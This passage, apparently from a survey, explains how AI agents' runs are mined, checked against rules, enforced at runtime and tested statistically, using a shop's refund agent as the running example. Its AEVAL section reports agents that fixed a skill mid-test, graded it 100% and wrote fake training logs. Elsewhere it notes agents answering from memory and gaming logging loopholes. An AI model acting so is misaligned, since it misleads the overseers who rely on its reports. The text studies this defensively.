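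Coarse labels also don't show whether the agent was doing the right thing. An agent that reads the faulty file and one that reads an irrelevant file both get the label "locating". *What Resolve Rate Hides* checks whether the agent touched the files that the benchmark's reference solution changes. Ordinary tasks have no reference solution, so the method has to infer the relevant files from the edits the agent kept and from what tests and other code refer to.

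#### States, predictability and pull requests

*GraphACM* keeps the detail but combines several runs of the same task into one graph whose nodes are states of the work. Runs that reach the same state by different routes meet at one node, and the method measures how far they agree on the next action. In the refund example, L P and P L would both lead to the state "order and policy known", so the false loop disappears. Orders from verified and unverified customers would also be separate states, which fixes the problem with the two shops. The hard part is deciding when two states are equivalent, which is simple enough for a refund but much harder for two half-edited programs.

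It's also possible to measure how much regularity there is. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) does this for the steps in models' written reasoning. It merges immediate repeats and then calculates the entropy of what comes after each step,

*H*(*a*) = −Σ *P*(*b* | *a*) log₂ *P*(*b* | *a*),

where *P*(*b* | *a*) is the share of times that step *b* follows step *a*. The result is 0 if the next step is always the same and 1 bit if it is a coin toss between two. In the refund log, after merging the repeated lookup, it is 0.72 bits after an order lookup, 0.54 after a policy check and 0 after a refund. On this measure, agents can have more or less of a process, and a developer could check whether a change to the agent had made it more predictable.

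Some researchers study the work around an agent rather than the agent's own steps. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) follows 29,585 pull requests (code changes proposed for review before they become part of a project) involving five AI coding tools. Software teams already handle pull requests in recognisable stages, so the researchers defined the stages in advance and measured how often and how quickly the work moved between them. This approach works even when the agent behaves erratically, but it doesn't show how the agent wrote the code.

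## Checking runs against a rule or a process model

A discovered graph describes what an agent did, but it doesn't mark a refund without a policy check as a mistake. Identifying such mistakes requires a norm, which can be a single rule, such as "a policy check comes before every refund", or a model of the whole process that defines which sequences are allowed. Conformance checking compares recorded sequences with the norm and locates the differences.

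### One rule and ten runs

In the shop's log, L is the order lookup, P the policy check, R the refund and N the notification. Six runs followed L P R N, two L R N, one L L P R N and one L P N. Nine of the ten runs contain a refund, and the two L R N runs break the rule.

The L P N run satisfies the rule only because it contains no refund. An agent that turned every customer away would also comply perfectly, so it is more useful to report two failures in the nine runs that contain a refund than two in all ten. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds this into the check by first working out which obligations a request activates. If a customer only asks when a parcel will arrive, the agent has no reason to read the refund policy.

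Analysts often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The refund rule becomes

¬R W P,

which means that no refund may happen until a policy check has happened. (W stands for "weak until", which also accepts a run with neither.)

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adapts this logic to agents. Its rules can refer to a tool's arguments and results, so the shop could also require that the agent has looked up every order it refunds. The paper draws on Declare, a process mining framework from 2007 in which analysts describe a process through rules and allow any behavior that doesn't break them. This suits agents, which can often do a job in several acceptable ways. But a rule covers only what its writer thought of. For example, the run L P R R N satisfies the refund rule even though the customer receives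 €160.

### Aligning runs with a model

Suppose the shop wants its agent to look up the order (L), check the policy (P), issue a refund if one is due (R), and notify the customer (N). This process model allows two sequences, L P R N and L P N.

An alignment matches a recorded run with the closest sequence that the model allows. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), which regards alignments as the state of the art, distinguishes three kinds of move. In a synchronous move, the run and the model contain the same step. In a log move, the run contains a step that the model doesn't allow there. In a model move, the model requires a step that the run lacks. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* writes an alignment as a list of pairs, with the symbol ≫ for a gap. The best alignment for L R N has one gap, where the policy check should be:

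| Recorded run | L | ≫ | R | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | L | P | R | N |

If each log or model move costs 1, this alignment costs 1. Matching the run with L P N instead would cost 2, because the refund would then be an extra step as well. The algorithm picks the cheapest alignment and calculates

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost in the worst case).

In the worst case nothing matches, so each recorded step adds 1 to the total, as does each of the three steps in the model's shortest sequence.

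| Variant | Runs | Cost per run | Worst case per run | Total cost | Total worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L P R N | 6 | 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 | 42 |
| L R N | 2 | 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 | 12 |
| L L P R N | 1 | 1 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 | 8 |
| L P N | 1 | 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 10 | | | 3 | 68 |

The log's fitness is therefore 1 − 3/68, or about 0.96. (*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* averages the fitness of the individual runs instead, which gives 0.954 rather than 0.956.)

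A manager who saw 0.96 on a dashboard would probably be satisfied, although the agent paid two of its nine refunds without checking the policy. The score is high because most steps in most runs match, and a harmless second lookup lowers it as much as a skipped policy check. If the agent had followed L R N in all ten runs, never checking the policy, its fitness would still be 1 − 10/60, or 0.83.

The shop could set the penalty at 10 for a missing policy check and 1 for any other mismatch. Fitness would then fall to 0.87 for the actual log and to 0.33 for the agent that never checks. But the right penalty isn't in the log, so someone at the shop has to choose it. The list of mismatches is more useful than the score, since it contains the missing step, its position and the runs that lack it.

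### SAP's coffee shop

Vu and colleagues, who work at the software company SAP, tried conformance checking and several other process mining methods on a group of agents. They call the approach Agent Behavior Mining. Within the XES standard, they defined six types of event:

| Event type | What it records |
|---|---|
| `prompt` | A message from the customer |
| `agent_start` | The point at which an agent begins work |
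| `call_llm` | A model call, with the model's name, tokens, cost, duration and any reasoning it returned |
| `execute_tool` | A tool call, with the tool's name, arguments and duration |
| `transfer_to_agent` | A handover to another agent |
| `agent_finish` | The point at which an agent stops |

There are also fields for errors, and most of the new field names follow OpenTelemetry's conventions.

The test system was a simulated coffee shop in which four agents, all running on GPT-4.1, took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled refunds. In one case, a customer asked for an espresso for Max. The order agent's model call used 372 input tokens and 27 output tokens and took 0.7 seconds. The tool that processed the order took another 3.7 seconds.

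Eighteen practitioners used the shop for an hour and produced 371 cases. The researchers induced some of the failures, including hallucinations and loops. When they compared the runs with a specification, they found that the order agent sometimes left out `calculate_total`. The barista agent skipped `estimate_prep_time` and then ran `remake_order_item`, which the specification didn't allow at that point. An alignment would represent the two skipped steps as model moves and the disallowed step as a log move.

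In the logs, the barista agent also handled similar orders in two ways. In 13 cases it estimated the preparation time before making the drink, and in 4 it skipped the estimate, but customers got their drinks either way.

The whole exercise used about 4.3 million tokens and cost $9.82, or less than 3 cents a case. Input made up 95% of the tokens. The order, inventory and barista agents used about a million tokens each, and the customer service agent used 604,000. On average, a case took 1 minute 49 seconds from prompt to result and involved 2.3 agents.

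#### What the practitioners thought

After using the shop, the eighteen practitioners explored dashboards of the results for half an hour and filled in a survey. They included six consultants, four enterprise architects and a security expert. Eleven were beginners with AI or had no experience of it. Fourteen picked process variants as one of the most valuable insights, nine picked agent performance and eight picked compliance. Fifteen reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency, and thirteen rated the insights as helpful or very helpful. The barriers to adoption they raised most often were governance and compliance, integration with other tools, and a lack of skills. One enterprise architect wanted a generated paragraph explaining why the final result had appeared.

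These answers measure how useful the dashboards seemed. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether participants made accurate judgements or better decisions, and that the novelty of the workshop or a wish to please may have influenced the ratings. The practitioners looked for compliance violations in the dashboards, but nobody scored their findings or had a second group read transcripts instead. The study therefore can't show whether a dashboard makes violations easier to find.

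The researchers list other limits. They studied one scenario, which they built themselves, with one model and agents that worked in sequence. Because they induced some of the failures, the log doesn't show how often such failures happen in a real business. And if a model doesn't return its reasoning, an analyst can see that an agent skipped a step but not why.

The researchers had designed the coffee shop, so they were well placed to specify its steps. A company with a working agent may have no process model, only a prompt of several pages. Vu and colleagues describe prompts as "de-facto process definitions" and think companies should manage them as carefully as process models. But an alignment algorithm can't use several pages of prose, so a person or a program has to turn the prompt into rules first.

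### Getting rules out of a prompt

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, do this with a program called AgentPex. The log-analysis survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues cites it for converting traces to a common form, but that is only its first stage. In the second stage, a language model reads the agent's system prompt and tool descriptions and extracts four kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example |
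|---|---|
| Output | Don't give the customer subjective comments |
| Transition | Don't write to the customer and call a tool in the same message |
| Forbidden edge | A listed pair of tool calls must never occur in sequence |
| Argument | The payment method for a refund must be in the customer's profile |

The model may extract only rules that the text states explicitly. For the airline agent in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, it found 68 output rules and 36 transition rules. AgentPex also predicts a plan and a final state for each task. In the last stage, a language model compares the run with each set of rules and gives a score out of 100.

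In one run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent cancelled the right two and got full marks from the benchmark, but AgentPex scored the run 85. The agent had said the new itinerary "makes more sense", which broke the rule against subjective comments. It had also combined text with a tool call four times, and it hadn't looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. That last step came from AgentPex's own predicted plan, so skipping it is weaker evidence of a violation than breaking a rule quoted from the prompt.

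Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 runs by three older models. Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 contained at least one violation. Much of this may be due to one formatting rule, which forbids combining text with a tool call. Claude broke it 449 times, in 128 of its 140 runs. OpenAI's o4-mini never broke that rule, but it was the only model to skip a required identity check before changing a customer's account, which it did seven times. It still received the highest average score of the three.

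The scores also count some mistakes twice. The rule about combining text with a tool call is partly about format and partly about sequence, so it can appear in two sets of rules, and breaking it then lowers both scores.

The researchers checked the extraction and the judging by hand, but only on small samples. Nine of ten extracted rules matched the prompt, and the tenth lacked a condition. None of the 13 violations they reviewed was a false alarm, but even if one flag in five were false, a sample of that size would have about a 5% chance of containing no false alarms.

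#### Rules that block their own preconditions

A program that enforces rules mechanically will apply even a badly written rule exactly, whereas a language model that judges runs may overlook it. In *NOMOS*, a preprint from the company Corners, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn the τ²-bench policies into rules for such a program. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action. The extracted rule blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until authentication was complete. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could use any of eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status.

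NOMOS compares each candidate rule with the tool descriptions to catch such defects. For example, it repairs or rejects rules that block their own preconditions or refer to arguments a tool doesn't have. Only 10 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline survived, and 5 of the 53 for the retailer. But only 29 of the airline candidates and 7 of the retail ones had a structural defect, so the rejection rates aren't error rates for the model. A larger model also produced some of the same defects.

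A well-formed rule can still be wrong. To catch such errors, Yu and colleagues apply each rule to recorded runs of an agent that operated without the rules. If a rule would have blocked most of the calls in successful runs, the rule is probably at fault. While developing NOMOS, they found one that would have blocked 95.9% of those calls. This is conformance checking in reverse, because it uses successful runs to test the rule. It only works if the recorded runs are mostly acceptable. If the agent habitually skipped a necessary check, the rule requiring that check will look too strict.

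#### Does the rule mean what the prompt means?

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls for both coverage and faithfulness in translating a policy into formal rules. Coverage means that every relevant requirement appears in the rules, and faithfulness means that every rule has a basis in the requirement it encodes. The procedure first splits the policy into numbered requirements. To test faithfulness, a translator that sees only the formal rule describes it in ordinary language, and the procedure compares this description with the source. If "within 30 days of delivery" comes back as "within 30 days of purchase", at least one of the translations is wrong.

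*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a "hard critic" to catch syntax errors and rules with no effect, and a "soft critic" to compare the rules' meaning with the original instructions. *VIGIL* (2026) builds its rules from the names of actions and arguments in the recorded run, so it can test each rule directly on the run. *interwhen* (2026) has a language model write a formal specification, then a checking program and a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof can rule out a faulty program, but the specification may still misstate the policy.

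None of this helps if the policy is vague. *interwhen* gives the examples "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction", and a list of tool calls can't show whether an agent complied with either. Even a clause that seems precise can have two readings. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of the airline agent's data-changing calls violated the policy, but the figure fell to 36.8% for the same runs when they read the clause on customer confirmation as allowing confirmation in batches. The airline would have to rewrite the clause to resolve this ambiguity, because better software can't.

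### Deviation and failure

A run that departs from the norm has deviated. A run that gives the customer the wrong result has failed. The refund agent can do either without the other:

| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | L P R N, with a refund of €80 | L P R N, with a refund of €100 |
| Departs from the model | L L P R N, after a mistyped order number | L R N, with a refund the policy forbids |

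The L P N run could belong in either column of the top row, depending on whether the shop owed the customer a refund.

Elkoussy and Perez measured answer accuracy and rule compliance separately. They gave seven models synthetic tasks that required up to 50 tool calls in a set order, and scored compliance as the weighted share of rules that each run satisfied. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right with a compliance score of 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B got 43% right with a compliance score of 0.87.

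Part of this gap comes from the rules themselves, which were derived from a single reference run of each task and mostly weighted the order and number of calls. Some models sent several calls at once where the reference run made them one by one, which breaks an ordering rule but may do no harm. Because several sequences of tool calls can be valid, *MANTRA* (2026) generates checks from the policy document for each task. A shop could do something similar by requiring a policy check before the refund but allowing any number of lookups.

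Some deviations matter even when the run ends well, though. In another experiment, Elkoussy and Perez gave models tools for reading files and asked them where specific functions were defined in 16 public code repositories. Qwen3.5-397B was correct about half the time, but its tool results never fully supported a correct answer. The researchers think the models were relying on memory. Across the models, accuracy fell from 52% on popular repositories to 24% on obscure ones, although the repositories may also have differed in size and complexity. If the models were answering from memory, skipping lookups did little harm where their memory was good, and a test on popular repositories alone would not have revealed the problem.

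Sharma and colleagues found a milder case, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes added prices itself when the rules required a calculator tool. In one run it correctly gave $248 + $259 as $507. They ask whether this is a bug or a sensible shortcut, and suggest that prompts should distinguish commands from advice. In their data, rule-breaking only weakly predicted failure. A failed run had a 68% chance of a lower output-rule score than a successful run, compared with 50% for random guessing.

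Compliance can also be superficial. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, warn that an agent may satisfy a formal rule by exploiting a loophole in the logging. For example, if the refund agent could pay customers through a general-purpose command, the log might contain no "issue refund" event for the rule to cover. They also note that events with the same label can be routine in one organisation and violations in another. Wang, Sun and colleagues similarly conclude that a run may satisfy one set of criteria and violate another, so a compliance score should be reported with the rules it is based on.

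### Checking before the action

All these checks can run after the agent has finished, when the whole trace is available and there is time for a slow judge. AgentPex took an average of 139 seconds per run and cost about 2 cents. The refund agent finishes in 9 seconds, so AgentPex would report an unchecked refund long after the agent had paid it.

The alternative is to check each tool call before it runs. *Sapien* (2026) allows a call only if the calls so far plus the new one could still be the start of a permitted sequence. With the shop's model, it would stop the refund in L R N. It would also stop the second lookup in L L P R N, because the model permits only one. In an alignment, that lookup adds a one-point penalty, but blocking it here could prevent a customer from getting a refund.

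Some rules can't be decided during a run. If every refund must eventually lead to a notification, an agent that has just paid a refund hasn't broken the rule, because it may still notify the customer. Elkoussy and Perez therefore leave "eventually" rules until the run has ended. A violation of the rule that a policy check must come before a refund can be detected during the run, as soon as the agent requests a refund without having made the check.

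For such rules, checking in advance can work well. With the NOMOS rules in force, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's data-changing calls, and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. Each decision took microseconds. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a rival system that consults a language model before every change, runs took 74% longer. Violations should fall when a program blocks them, so the effect on the customers' tasks is more informative. The airline agent became significantly more likely to succeed every time when it attempted the same task two, three or four times. It also made 116 changes instead of 353.

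Elkoussy and Perez got more mixed results. In one setting, their program blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. Compliance rose for five of the seven models, by as much as 27 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and fell slightly for the other two. In a stricter setting, the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule. For three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compliance was then lower than with no enforcement, because the agents had no chance to recover.

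They also warn that stopping a run can do harm, because it may leave a transaction half finished. If the program stops the refund agent between the refund and the e-mail, the customer gets €80 without an explanation and may ask for it again. A shop would be safer blocking only the calls it can't undo, using a few rules whose violation is certain at that moment, and checking the rest after the run.

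## Testing agents whose runs vary

Suppose the shop rewrites its refund agent's instructions to make the e-mails friendlier, and wants to know before release whether the agent still handles refunds as well as before. With ordinary software, a developer would give both versions the same inputs and compare the outputs. But the refund agent can handle the same request differently even when its instructions stay the same, so one bad run doesn't show that the new instructions are worse.

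### Why identical requests lead to different runs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most likely one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how a small difference can grow in an agent. If the model asks the customer a question in one run and looks up the order in another, the two runs continue from different text and diverge further.

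A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a developer can repeat the draws by fixing the seed. A fixed seed and a temperature of zero often aren't enough to reproduce a result, though people commonly assume they are, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). The token probabilities can still change slightly. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the program picks.

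The order of the additions depends on how many requests other customers are sending. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time it repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data. But a provider processes many requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the processor splits up its sums. Willison quotes Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that changes in load, and therefore in batch size, are the main reason nearly all LLM services give varying answers.

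A post on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, summarises a test in which the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, they got only one answer, so the variation had come from batch size, not random draws.

Making answers repeatable slows a server down, though. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server with ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens a second. When an eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use slower calculations, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. The paper suggests this may be why people mostly reserve repeatable calculations for debugging and verification.

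The model is only one source of variation. The table applies Hydari and Iqbal's classification to the refund agent:

| Source | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | The model asks a question before looking up the order | A fixed seed, if everything else stays the same |
| Shared hardware | Two nearly tied words change places | Special calculations on the shop's own server; a seed usually won't help with a commercial service |
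| Text given to the model | The agent remembers an earlier complaint | Saving the exact text and using it again |
| Retries and time-outs | A slow payment service makes the agent try again | Controlled timing and an unchanged program, in some cases |
| Tools and websites | The order database has changed since yesterday | A snapshot, or recorded responses |
| Model updates | The provider replaces the model | A dated model version, for as long as the provider offers it |

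A fixed seed is also of limited use for comparing versions of an agent. New instructions change the model's probabilities, so the same random draws can still produce different words. A pass with one seed covers only one of the many runs that customers might get. It makes more sense to fix the database and the model version, let the draws vary, and run each test many times.

Even researchers often omit the settings others would need to repeat their work. *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering* (Li and Storhaug, 2026) examined 18 conference papers. All of them named their models, but only three gave exact versions, which take almost no effort to record, and only two tested the effect of temperature. The sample was small and not meant to be representative.

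### A verdict over repeated runs

An agent's true pass rate is the share of runs that would pass if the shop could repeat a test forever. The shop sees only a finite number of runs, *n*, and an observed pass rate, *p̂*. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate:

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. Some results look more reassuring than they are:

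| Result | 95% interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |

After nine passes in ten, the agent could plausibly fail one customer in fifty or two in five.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), an agent-testing framework released in March, uses this interval to give one of three verdicts. The tester first sets a minimum pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", and AgentAssay refers the decision to a person. With a minimum of 85%, even ten passes out of ten are inconclusive, and only the last result in the table passes, narrowly.

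More runs don't always give a conclusive result. If the agent's true rate is exactly the minimum, a 95% interval will contain that rate about 95% of the time, however narrow it is. A team that requires 90% therefore needs an agent noticeably better than 90%, or it will keep getting inconclusive results.

The average pass rate can also give a poor idea of how dependable an agent is. An agent with a 90% pass rate has only a 43% chance of passing eight independent runs in a row (0.9⁸). With an 80% pass rate, the chance is still 17%, so a developer who sees eight straight passes can't rule out the lower rate.

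### Comparing two versions

To detect a fall from pass rate *p*₁ to *p*₂, the shop needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / ( *p*₁ − *p*₂ )²

runs of each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, *n* is about 200, or 400 runs in total. If the shop tests only for a fall and ignores improvements, it needs about 155 per version. Smaller changes are much more expensive to detect: a fall from 90% to 85% takes nearly 700 runs per version.

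The shop must also decide how to divide the runs among tasks. Two hundred runs of one task don't measure how the agent performs on the others. But if the shop tests 50 tasks separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an unchanged agent has a 92% chance of triggering at least one. AgentAssay corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tasks.

Another option is to run both versions on the same tasks and look only at the tasks where the results differ. If the new version fails 30 tasks that the old one passed, and passes only 10 that the old one failed, it is probably worse. McNemar's test calculates how likely an imbalance at least this large would be if the two versions were equally good. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) uses it to compare two modes of several bug-fixing agents, with one run per task in the main experiment. But the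 researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't measure how much a second run would differ. They therefore repeated both modes twice with Qwen3.5. With Claude Haiku 4.5 they repeated only the new mode, so that model's reported gains still depend on a single run of the old mode.

### What AgentAssay adds

Bhardwaj estimates that a suite of 50 tests with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming $5 to $15 a run. Simple agents are far cheaper to test. The same 5,000 runs would cost about $130 at the cost per case of SAP's coffee shop. A team that changes its agent several times a day still has good reason to want fewer runs.

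AgentAssay can stop a test early once the result is clear. Its sequential test, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, keeps a running score that starts at zero. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a 90% agent from an 80% agent, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting the better one and a 10% chance of accepting the worse one. Each pass changes the score by ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12, and each failure by ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.69. The test accepts the agent once the score falls to −2.25 and rejects it once the score rises to 2.89. Twenty straight passes are therefore enough to accept the agent, and five straight failures to reject it.

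By Bhardwaj's formulas, this test takes about 54 runs on average for either agent, compared with about 100 for a test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates. Both figures are for checking one version against a set standard, which takes fewer runs than comparing two versions. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for the worse agent, which doesn't follow from the formulas.

#### Coverage and mutation

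AgentAssay also tries to measure how thorough a set of tests is. It calculates what share of the agent's tools, paths, internal states, extreme input values and supported models the tests cover, then combines the five shares into one score.

Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so AgentAssay estimates the total with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. It adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of paths observed, where *f*₁ is the number of paths seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. The shop's ten-run log has four distinct paths, two seen once and one seen twice. The estimate is therefore 4 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 6 paths, and path coverage is 4/6, or 67%. Ten runs are too few for a reliable estimate, but the principle is sensible, because if many paths have appeared only once, there are probably more to find.

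Tests with high coverage can still miss mistakes. AgentAssay looks for this weakness with mutation testing, which deliberately damages the agent and checks whether the tests fail. A mutation might delete an instruction, remove a tool, swap the model or cut off part of the input. If the shop deletes the instruction to check the refund policy and its tests check only the final payment, the damaged agent may still pass. The shop then learns that it needs a test for the policy check.

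Because an agent's results vary between runs, one different result isn't enough to show that the tests detected the damage from a mutation. AgentAssay checks for a changed verdict, a significant difference in pass rates or a shift in the agent's behaviour. Testing 12 mutations this way on 20 tasks, with 50 runs per task for each mutation, would require 12,000 runs.

#### How far the savings hold

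Bhardwaj tested five models on online shopping, customer support and writing code, in 7,605 runs that cost $227. He claims that the sequential test needs 78% fewer runs than a fixed 100-run test, that "fingerprints" of the agent's behaviour detect 86% of changes where pass rates detect none, and that the full system can save 100% of the cost.

Every run passed in the experiment behind these claims, so the sequential test stopped after 22 passes each time. That early stopping produced the 78% figure. An agent that sometimes failed would usually have needed more runs.

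The fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers that describe a run, including which tools the agent used, how long it took and whether it recovered from errors. Bhardwaj compares the fingerprints of two groups of runs to see if they differ. No pass rate had fallen in his experiment, so the pass-rate tests had nothing to detect. His account doesn't mention a deliberate change to the agents either, so it's unclear how many of the fingerprint detections were real changes and how many were false alarms. He says that experiments with planted regressions are in preparation. A changed fingerprint also isn't necessarily a regression. If the shop wants friendlier, longer e-mails and gets them, the fingerprint will change.

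The 100% saving comes from analysing stored traces without running the agent. This is useful for checking past runs against new rules, but it can't show whether a new version is worse, because the new version has no traces yet, as Bhardwaj's own theorem states. The shop could still save up to half its runs by reusing the old version's results, if the model and tools haven't changed since.

AgentAssay's rule for comparing versions also has a flaw. It reports a regression only if the fall is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least as large as the smallest one the tester cares about. If the true fall is exactly that size, chance will make the observed fall smaller about half the time, and the rule will miss the regression, however many runs the tester does. This contradicts the paper's claim about the rule's statistical power. A tester worried about a 10-point fall could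 avoid the problem by setting the threshold to a smaller number, such as 5.

In the paper's comparison table, AgentAssay has all 13 listed features and each of its five rivals has only a few. Bhardwaj chose the features himself, and one of them is having a published paper. He says an existing tool called agentrial already runs agents repeatedly, calculates Wilson intervals and tests for regressions. AgentAssay has more methods, but the experiments so far don't show that it catches more regressions.

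### What decides if a run passed

All these calculations start with a list of passes and failures. A test oracle is whatever decides which is which, and different oracles can disagree about the same refund run:

| Oracle | Check | Mistake it can make |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | The database contains one refund of €80 | Passes L R N, in which the agent never checked the policy |
| Required steps | A policy check comes before any refund | Passes L P R N with a refund of €100 |
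| Reference path | The steps are exactly L P R N | Fails L L P R N because of a harmless second lookup |
| Model as judge | A language model reads the run and grades it | Can miss errors, invent them or change its mind |

The shop can check the final state and a few required steps, and these checks are deterministic. A reference path works best for a procedure that allows only one sequence of steps.

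When the right answer to a test is unknown, the tester can sometimes compare two runs instead. For example, changing the order in which the agent's tools are listed shouldn't change the size of a customer's refund. AgentAssay includes checks of this kind, called metamorphic relations. They can expose inconsistencies, but an agent that always refunds €100 would pass this check even when the amount is wrong.

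A tester needs a person or a model to decide whether an e-mail is friendly. Evidence on how well models judge runs is mixed. People checking by hand confirmed nearly all of GPT-5's flags on airline runs in Cao and colleagues' study, but only about half of the failures that a model had accepted as real in Lin and colleagues' study. The two models had different tasks and evidence, so neither result is a general accuracy rate.

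An unreliable judge also makes regressions harder to detect. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good runs and 30% of bad ones. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% would appear to pass 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 88.5%, of its runs. If its true rate fell to 80%, it would appear to pass 82%. The 10-point fall has shrunk to 6.5 points, and the shop would need about 460 runs per version to detect it instead of 200. (Bhardwaj simply multiplies the agent's accuracy by the judge's, which leaves out the bad runs that the judge passes.)

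Extra runs can't correct the judge's bias either; they only make the biased estimate more precise. The shop would have to grade a sample of runs by hand to find out how often the judge passes bad ones.

### An agent that repairs its work and then grades it

In *AEVAL*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, describe how a test can produce false passes even when the agent reports the final result truthfully. They test "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent to do a particular job. A developer who changes a skill needs to know whether it still works for the people who will install it.

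An agent that tests a skill by using it can repair the skill during the test and then report that it works. In one such test, the skill failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent added the entry, ran the skill again and scored it 100%, using criteria it had written after seeing the corrected output. The score applied to the repaired copy, but customers would have received the original, which still lacked the entry.

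AEVAL, the researchers' testing system, changes the procedure in three ways:

- It writes the criteria before the agent runs the skill.
- A separate grading agent reads the output and the full record of the run but can't change either.
- If a criterion was met only because the agent repaired something, it counts as failed.

The researchers tried AEVAL on a skill for image segmentation whose instructions contained the wrong command names. It gave `segment_train`, for example, instead of `train`. An ordinary test scored the skill at 100%, because the agent corrected the name after the first error. AEVAL recorded three initial errors and two repairs, and marked the skill as failing the criterion that command names should work without modification. It also suggested a correction to the faulty line, which the developer could accept with a click.

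In AEVAL, Anand and colleagues also had to stop agents from making up results. When a group of processors was unreachable, the agents had written fake training logs and graded them as passes. After the researchers added an instruction against simulated output, the agent reported the connection failure. The researchers acknowledge that a capable agent could ignore the instruction, and that preventing the agent from writing to the skill's files would be a stronger defence against hidden repairs.

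A repair should count as a failure when the shop is testing a skill, because it reveals a defect, but as a success when the shop is testing whether the agent can recover from a broken tool.

A separate grader doesn't guarantee consistent grades. Anand and colleagues ran AEVAL on one skill with a Claude-based agent and a GPT-based agent, three times each. Both found the same underlying problems, but the Claude-based agent marked an average of 41% of its suggested fixes as serious enough to block a release, while the GPT-based agent marked 82%. Six runs is a very small sample, and each agent graded its own set of runs, so differences between the runs may explain some of the gap. Still, the definition of "serious" could be read either way, and a developer's release could depend on which agent did the grading.

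The researchers report mostly individual cases and have put off a full quantitative study. The cases show that self-repair can hide defects, but not how often it does or how many hidden repairs AEVAL misses.

### Replaying a recorded run

Replay is an attempt to remove the variation that comes from tools and websites, and it also keeps tests from moving real money. The shop can replay the refund run with its new instructions as follows:

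1. It takes a recorded run of the old version, including the arguments and result of every tool call.
2. It gives the new version the same customer message and lets the model respond freely.
3. When the model asks for order 4417, a replay program finds the matching call in the recording and returns the saved result.
4. When the model asks for the policy on "faulty goods", the program does the same.
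5. When the model requests a refund of €80, the program returns "Refund accepted" without paying anyone.

The shop can then check the new run with any of its oracles. If the new version skips the policy check, the replay program can still respond to the refund request, and the test will catch the missing step.

The method fails when the new version does something the old one didn't. If it asks for the policy on "damaged deliveries" or tries to refund €100, the recording contains no response. Hydari and Iqbal describe what an agent observes as a function of its action and the state of the world at that moment. A recording contains that function's output only for the actions the old version took, so the shop needs a working tool to produce the output for any others.

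When the runs diverge, the replay program has three options, each with a drawback. It can stop and report the divergence, which leaves the test unfinished. It can call the real tool, which might issue a real refund. Or it can use a language model to generate a plausible response, but then the agent may succeed or fail because of a policy the model invented.

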